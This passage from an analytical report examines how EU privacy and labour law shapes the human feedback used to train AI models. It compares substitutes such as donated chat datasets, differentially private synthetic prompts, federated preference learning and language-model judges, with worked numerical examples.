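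The AI Act lets developers use sensitive data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. This exception originally covered only high-risk systems, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 extended it to other systems. It applies to bias that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A developer could probably use it to check whether a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, but not to find out which tone each group prefers.

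Another partial solution is for a data company to keep the raters' names and give the developer only a code for each person. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under a Court of Justice ruling, such data may be personal for the company that can identify people but not for an independent recipient that can't. The Council's position would clarify this in the GDPR.

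However, a data company that collects ratings on the developer's instructions may count as the developer's processor, in which case the ratings would remain personal data for both. Codes also give weak protection in a team of 40, where age, nationality and degree may be enough to identify someone.

### Monitoring, access and confidential work

EU law limits how developers can check whether raters are paying attention. Recording a rater's screen or keystrokes must be necessary and proportionate. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

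EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers online crowdwork as well as delivery and taxi platforms, and it bans platforms from using automated systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or health. A crowdwork platform therefore couldn't use software to guess its raters' ethnicity from their names, even to check whether the panel was balanced, and would have to ask them instead.

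Workers can also use privacy law to find out how a platform judges them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes the case of six Uber drivers who asked for their data and information about how the platform handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola and ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain some automated decisions.

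A rater who lost work after disagreeing with staff could make a similar request. The scores and comments behind such decisions would help show whether a filter was removing careless raters or people with unusual opinions. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute warn that the Digital Omnibus could let companies resist requests workers make to gather evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's version appears less restrictive, because Lewis Silkin's example of an abusive request is someone sending many similar requests solely to cause harm.

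A contractor who writes demonstrations may have a good example from an earlier job, but trade secret law or a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from sharing it. For a former bank analyst, deleting the client's name from a spreadsheet isn't enough if the bank's method is also secret. She can use her general skills to write a similar task, but it will probably be tidier than the original, with fewer missing figures and contradictory instructions.

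Chats from business accounts could show how people do everyday work with confidential documents, but developers usually exclude these chats from training data. Such work may therefore be underrepresented in both contractors' and users' data. A developer could fill part of the gap by paying companies to share selected chats or documents, with employees' and clients' personal details removed.

### How far the law makes feedback less representative

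Privacy law can make feedback less representative because it disproportionately removes data from people who object, children, and people discussing subjects such as health. A developer that trained on the remaining data without correcting for this would learn less about what these people need.

Supporters of looser rules also argue that asking for permission is impractical. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, an article by the law firm Noerr, calls reliance on consent for AI training barely workable. This argument is strong when the data is scraped from the web, because a developer may have no way to contact the people concerned, but much weaker when the data is feedback from users with accounts, because the developer can ask them in the chat window. Feedback can also be useful in small amounts. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts.

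A developer could invite a random sample of users to join a paid panel, ask for explicit consent to use sensitive chats, and let them leave at any time. The panel's answers would still be biased if those who joined differed from those who refused. If r is the share who agree, the error is

(1 − r) × (average among those who agree − average among those who refuse)

Suppose 10% of invited users agree to join the panel, and on health questions they prefer a blunt answer 50% of the time, compared with 61% for those who refuse. The panel then underestimates users' preference for blunt answers by 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 percentage points, and inviting more people won't reduce this error. If better pay or privacy raised participation to 50% and the 11-point difference stayed the same, the error would fall to 5.5 points.

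A random invitation still has an advantage over an opt-in setting, because the developer knows whom it asked. It can compare those who joined with those who refused, then try harder to recruit the missing groups. If the setting is hidden in a menu, the developer can't distinguish people who refused from people who never saw it.

King and Saade recommend that US policymakers require companies to get users' agreement before training on their chats. If companies responded by adding a setting that few people found, they would get a small sample of volunteers. Requiring them to ask every user a clear question would probably produce a larger and more varied sample, while still giving people control over their data.

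Weaker privacy rules wouldn't necessarily produce more honest data either. The EDPB warns that mass collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves. The tenant, for instance, might not mention her unpaid rent.

American law also lets developers use most adults' consumer chats, but their feedback is still unrepresentative. Very few of Meta AI's answers get a heart, and privacy law doesn't cause the lack of feedback on the rest. Developers can correct many of these gaps with paid, voluntary samples. These samples are hardest to build when the user can't give the necessary permission alone, such as when the user is a child or the chat includes a relative's medical details or an employer's documents.

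## Tests of substitutes for users' private data

A developer that can't read its users' chats can instead study chats that other people have agreed to share, generate artificial prompts that resemble the real ones, train on users' devices without collecting their data, or have a language model judge answers in the users' place. EU law gives developers a reason to try these substitutes, since they may have to show that less intrusive methods wouldn't work as well as using private data.

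### Chats that people gave away

The public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million conversations. Both came from websites that offered free access to language models in return for permission to publish the chats, and neither site required an account.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) hosted two chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Visitors had to agree to data collection and then confirm that the team could publish their chats. The conversations took place from April 2023 to May 2024 and came from about 205,000 internet addresses, of which 22% were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

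WildChat collected its data through a free chatbot with no login, which probably attracted unusual users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that they may have had lower incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that this way of collecting data may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed uses. The records support this, since 10.5% of users' messages triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity filters, and most of the messages flagged by OpenAI's filter were sexual. One ready-made prompt for getting explicit stories from the model appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

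In a sample of English conversations from Zhao and colleagues' users, 62% of opening prompts were requests for writing help or creative writing, and only 6.7% were about coding. The researchers had expected their users to come mostly from the IT community and to ask a lot about programming.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset from a website where people could chat with one model or compare two. They describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics and found that most of the questions concerned coding and software. Two topics contained many prompts that were built from the same template and may have come from automated scripts.

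*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions. People testing a model write real prompts, but they may ask a riddle they already know the answer to. They lose nothing if the model gets it wrong, unlike someone who needs help with a broken boiler.

### Donated chats compared with ordinary use

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. The study grouped about 12,000 Copilot users by how many days they were active over six months in 2024. The table shows the share of conversations on each of four subjects.

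| Subject | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users look more like Copilot's heaviest users than its typical ones. Copilot isn't a neutral standard, because people go to a search engine to look things up, and simple lookups made up 62% of Copilot's tasks at the start of the period. But a company whose customers use its assistant to plan holidays and compare prices would learn little about those tasks from WildChat. Later parts of the larger WildChat release also contain so many automated requests that Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

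Donated chats also go out of date as the user base changes. In the Copilot records, individual users changed their habits very little, while the user base as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Following the same volunteers for longer would therefore miss most of the change.

Donated chats mostly lack users' judgments of the responses. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that WildChat's users gave no ratings. Zheng and colleagues left their users' votes out of the public release. Other researchers have had to infer satisfaction from users' follow-up messages, as in *WildFeedback* (2024).

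Zheng and colleagues used users' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models, then trained a small Llama model on them. It scored 5.86 on MT-Bench. Another version, trained on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, scored 6.03. The second version had more training text, but the result suggests that a better model's answers were at least as useful for training as a weaker model's answers that users had approved.

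People can also donate chats they have already had. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their GDPR right of access to get their ChatGPT histories, then gave them to researchers. They had written these chats in the ordinary product, probably without expecting researchers to read them, so the chats should reflect real needs better than chats on a research site. But participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded light users, and people with embarrassing histories could decline.

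### Artificial prompts with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a program produces from a dataset. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as a single prompt. For every set S of possible outputs, the program M must satisfy

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

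If a program has a 1% chance of producing some revealing output without the tenant's prompt about her heating, adding the prompt can raise that chance to at most about 1.1% when ε is 0.1. The limit is about 18% when ε is 2.91, and when ε is 5.98 the output could become almost certain. These are worst cases, and real leaks are usually much smaller, but a differentially private method can still provide only a weak guarantee.

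In the Google Research study *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used this guarantee to keep users' prompts away from the contractors who answer and judge them. Deleting names would not have been enough, since the team found at least a thousand sensitive passages in about 12,000 published prompts from the LMSYS website, even though the publishers had tried to remove conversations that contained personal information.

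Their method has four steps:

1. Train a language model to write prompts like the real ones, while limiting each real prompt's influence on the model and adding random noise to every update.
2. Have this model write a million artificial prompts, and sort them by meaning into 1,000 clusters.
3. Assign each real prompt to the nearest cluster, count the real prompts in each one, and add noise to the counts.
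4. Select artificial prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

The team tested this on 180,000 real English prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used in place of contractors, answered the real prompts and, separately, the artificial ones, and the team trained small Llama models on each set of prompts and answers. GPT-4 compared these models' answers to 800 other real prompts with those of a model trained on prompts from academic datasets.

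| Training prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Real prompts, no privacy guarantee | 68.9% |
| Artificial prompts, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Artificial prompts, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Artificial prompts without steps 3 and 4, ε = 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real prompts and answers, trained with noise, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Academic prompts | 50% |

Replacing real prompts with artificial ones lowered performance by only 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with 19 points for academic prompts. This is good evidence that a developer can keep most of the average benefit of users' prompts without showing those prompts to contractors.

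The guarantee applies to each prompt rather than each person. If someone contributed ten prompts, the limit on their combined effect would use ten times ε, which is 29 even in the stricter version and gives almost no protection. To protect people, a developer would have to cap the number of prompts per user or add more noise.

The method also doesn't show which answers users prefer. In a reinforcement learning test, artificial prompts again worked about as well as real ones, but the reward model was trained on public preference data. An artificial prompt may ask for an email to a landlord about broken heating, but no real tenant wrote it, so whoever judges the answers must guess what a tenant would need.

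### Why rare requests suffer most

The method adds noise with the same standard deviation to every cluster's count, however many real prompts the cluster contains. In the main tests the standard deviation was 10. An average cluster contained 180 real prompts, so the typical error was about 6%. In a cluster of 10, the typical error would be as large as the count, and there would be about a 16% chance that the noisy count fell to zero or below, in which case the method would select no prompts of that kind.

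The first step can cause a more serious loss. Thousands of similar prompts push the model in the same direction and outweigh the noise, but five may not. If the model never learns to write a certain kind of request, there are no artificial examples of it to select later, whatever the counts are. Using more clusters doesn't solve this and leaves fewer real prompts in each one. Yu and colleagues found that beyond a certain number of clusters, the artificial prompts stopped becoming more realistic or became less so.

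Their main results are averages over all requests, which could easily hide such a loss. If 1% of the test prompts were of a rare kind and the win rate on these fell from 69% to 40%, the overall rate would fall by only 0.3 points, about the margin of error the team reports.

Researchers have measured how differential privacy affects small groups in data other than chat prompts. *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023) summarizes earlier findings that differentially private training can harm some subgroups. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) measured how the sizes of groups in artificial tables and images change with ε. Chat prompts need their own test because a rare request may share most of its words with common ones.

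Noise is less of a problem in larger datasets. ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so even a request made in one message in a million would appear 18,000 times a week, far more than noise of this size could hide. The problem is much worse for a hospital's chatbot with a few thousand users, although it may have the most sensitive data.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) extends the approach from prompts to preferences. The method sorts private comparisons into clusters that seem to reflect similar tastes and trains a small reward model on each, adding noise during training. A language model then writes several answers to each of a set of public prompts. For each prompt, the method picks a cluster at random, favouring larger ones, and records the answers its reward model scores highest and lowest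 as a new comparison.

With ε at 2, a small model trained on these artificial comparisons had a 56% win rate on one of Anthropic's datasets, compared with 37% for a model trained on the real comparisons. It is more likely that the new answers were better than the old ones than that adding noise improved people's judgments. Better answers would help even if the method had captured people's tastes only roughly.

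The method discards clusters with too few comparisons, because the smallest cluster determines the privacy loss. It could therefore exclude a small group with distinctive tastes, even if the developer recruited its members carefully. The comparisons in these tests came from datasets built with crowdworkers and volunteers, so the results don't show how well the method would capture the preferences of a product's users.

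### Training on users' devices

Federated learning keeps the data on users' phones and computers and sends the training to them. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) applies it to preference comparisons. A full reward model would require too much computation on each device, so the method uses a simpler model, called a selector, that only has to pick the better of two answers. It works as follows:

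1. The developer sends the current selector to the participating devices.
2. Each device trains it on its own user's choices.
3. The devices send back their updated selectors, but not the chats or choices.
4. The developer combines the updates into one selector and repeats the process.
5. The finished selector chooses between pairs of answers on the developer's own computers, and direct preference optimization trains the language model on these choices.

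The main advantage is that users judge answers to their own requests. The tenant can pick the friendly two-line note knowing that she is behind on the rent, and neither her choice nor her reason for it has to leave her phone. But the combined selector learns only what many users' choices have in common. If most people who ask for such letters want firm ones, it will choose a firm letter for everyone unless the prompt gives a reason for an exception.

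How the developer combines the updates also determines whom the selector represents. Federated systems often give more weight to devices with more data. If 90 people make 10 choices each and 10 people make 200 each, the 10 heavy users supply 2,000 of the 2,900 choices, so a tenth of the users get 69% of the weight. Weighting everyone equally would correct this but give a noisier result. People with old phones or poor connections may also take part less often, and the developer can't examine their data to see what is missing.

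Keeping the chats on the device doesn't fully protect privacy, because an updated selector can reveal something about the choices that trained it. A developer can add differential privacy, but the noise again hides small groups. The developer also still needs prompts for the final step, and if these are unlike its users' requests, the selector has to rate answers to questions it had little training on.

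### Language models as judges

A developer that uses AI judges needs no new data from users, but it has to trust that the judges prefer what users prefer. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this against users' votes on 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because popular questions attract more votes, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the answers into four levels of popularity.

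They then checked how well language models could rank real answers by popularity. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Judge | Average rank correlation | How often it picked the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |
| Claude | 0.18 | 16% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14% |
| Predictor using scores for logic, emotion and expression | 0.36 | 44% |

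The judges were poor predictors, though the last column may exaggerate this. Three of them had median correlations of plus or minus 0.258, which is possible with four answers only if the judge gave some answers equal scores. If the team counted ties as failures, a judge could do worse than random guessing just by giving tied scores.

The predictor in the last row used scores that DeepSeek assigned to each answer. A language model could therefore recognize features related to votes, but it combined them badly in its overall judgment. This suggests using real people's choices to adjust an AI judge instead of replacing people altogether.

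The team also asked language models to write answers aimed at each level of popularity. For higher levels, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. The popularity of real answers was more strongly associated with emotion and memorable expression, and had a slight negative association with explicit reasoning. A predictor trained on the models' answers identified the intended best answer 90% of the time among other AI answers, but identified the best real answer only 25% of the time, no better than chance. AI judgments can therefore be very consistent without matching what people respond to.

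Readers' votes on website answers are an imperfect measure of what people want from a chatbot. They depend on an answer's timing, its author's reputation and the website's ranking system, and they come from an audience instead of the person who asked. Readers may upvote a funny answer to a tax question even if it would annoy someone with a deadline. When 100 human annotators compared ordinary AI answers with matching real ones, they preferred the AI answers 60% of the time. AI judges may therefore predict private choices between two answers better than they predict public popularity.

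### Simulated people

A developer can also ask a model to play a particular person, such as a 60-year-old teacher in Brazil, and choose the answer that person would prefer. To replace a panel, simulated people would have to reproduce both the differences between groups and the disagreement within them.

In the earlier example, group A prefers answer x 70% of the time and group B 20%. If 55% of users belong to A, x wins 47.5% of comparisons, so y is the more popular answer. Now suppose the model stereotypes each group, so that every simulated member of A picks x and every simulated member of B picks y. Answer x then wins 55% of the time. Training on the model's choices would favour the less popular answer, even though the model correctly identified which answer each group favours.

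There are reasons to worry about using substitutes for users' private data. People in the same demographic group often disagreed in the DICES ratings, and language models' usual answers left out the preferences of most participants in Meta's five-country survey. Asking a model for diverse values widens the range of its answers, but the mix may not match how common those values are among users.

The tests described earlier can't show whether substitutes can replace users' private data, because researchers designed the simulated users to test training methods, not to match real people's preferences.

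A better test would give a model each person's traits, as recorded in a dataset such as PRISM, and ask it to predict that person's ratings. Researchers would then compare the predicted and actual ratings, looking at the gaps between groups and the spread within them as well as the averages. They would need new ratings, because PRISM's published ones may be in the model's training data.

### What each substitute keeps

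The table compares the four approaches on the parts of a dataset that can be representative or unrepresentative.

| Substitute | Prompts | People | Situation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chats | Real, but shaped by the website | Volunteers, often heavy users or testers | Often a real need, but on research sites users know that others may read the chat | None, and usually no ratings |
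| Artificial prompts with differential privacy | Common requests in roughly the right shares | Not kept, so someone else must judge | Mostly lost | Set by the developer for whoever judges |
| Training on devices | Stay with the user, so the developer needs others for the final step | Users who take part, combined into one model | Present when the user chooses, then averaged | Users follow their own standards |
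| AI judges and simulated people | Any the developer supplies | Imitated | Only what the prompt describes | Written by the developer |

The evidence that companies use these approaches also varies. Companies already use AI judges in commercial training, as Anthropic does with its constitution. Developers and researchers have used WildChat to train models and build tests, including WildBench. Yu and colleagues worked with Google, but they tested their method on published chats, so their work doesn't establish that Google trains its products this way. The work on federated preferences likewise describes a research method and doesn't establish that any particular company uses it.

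A developer could combine approaches, for example by using artificial prompts to cover common requests and paying a panel of consenting users to judge the answers. The panelists could also share some of their own recent requests and the circumstances behind them, which would restore some of the rare cases and personal details missing from the artificial prompts.
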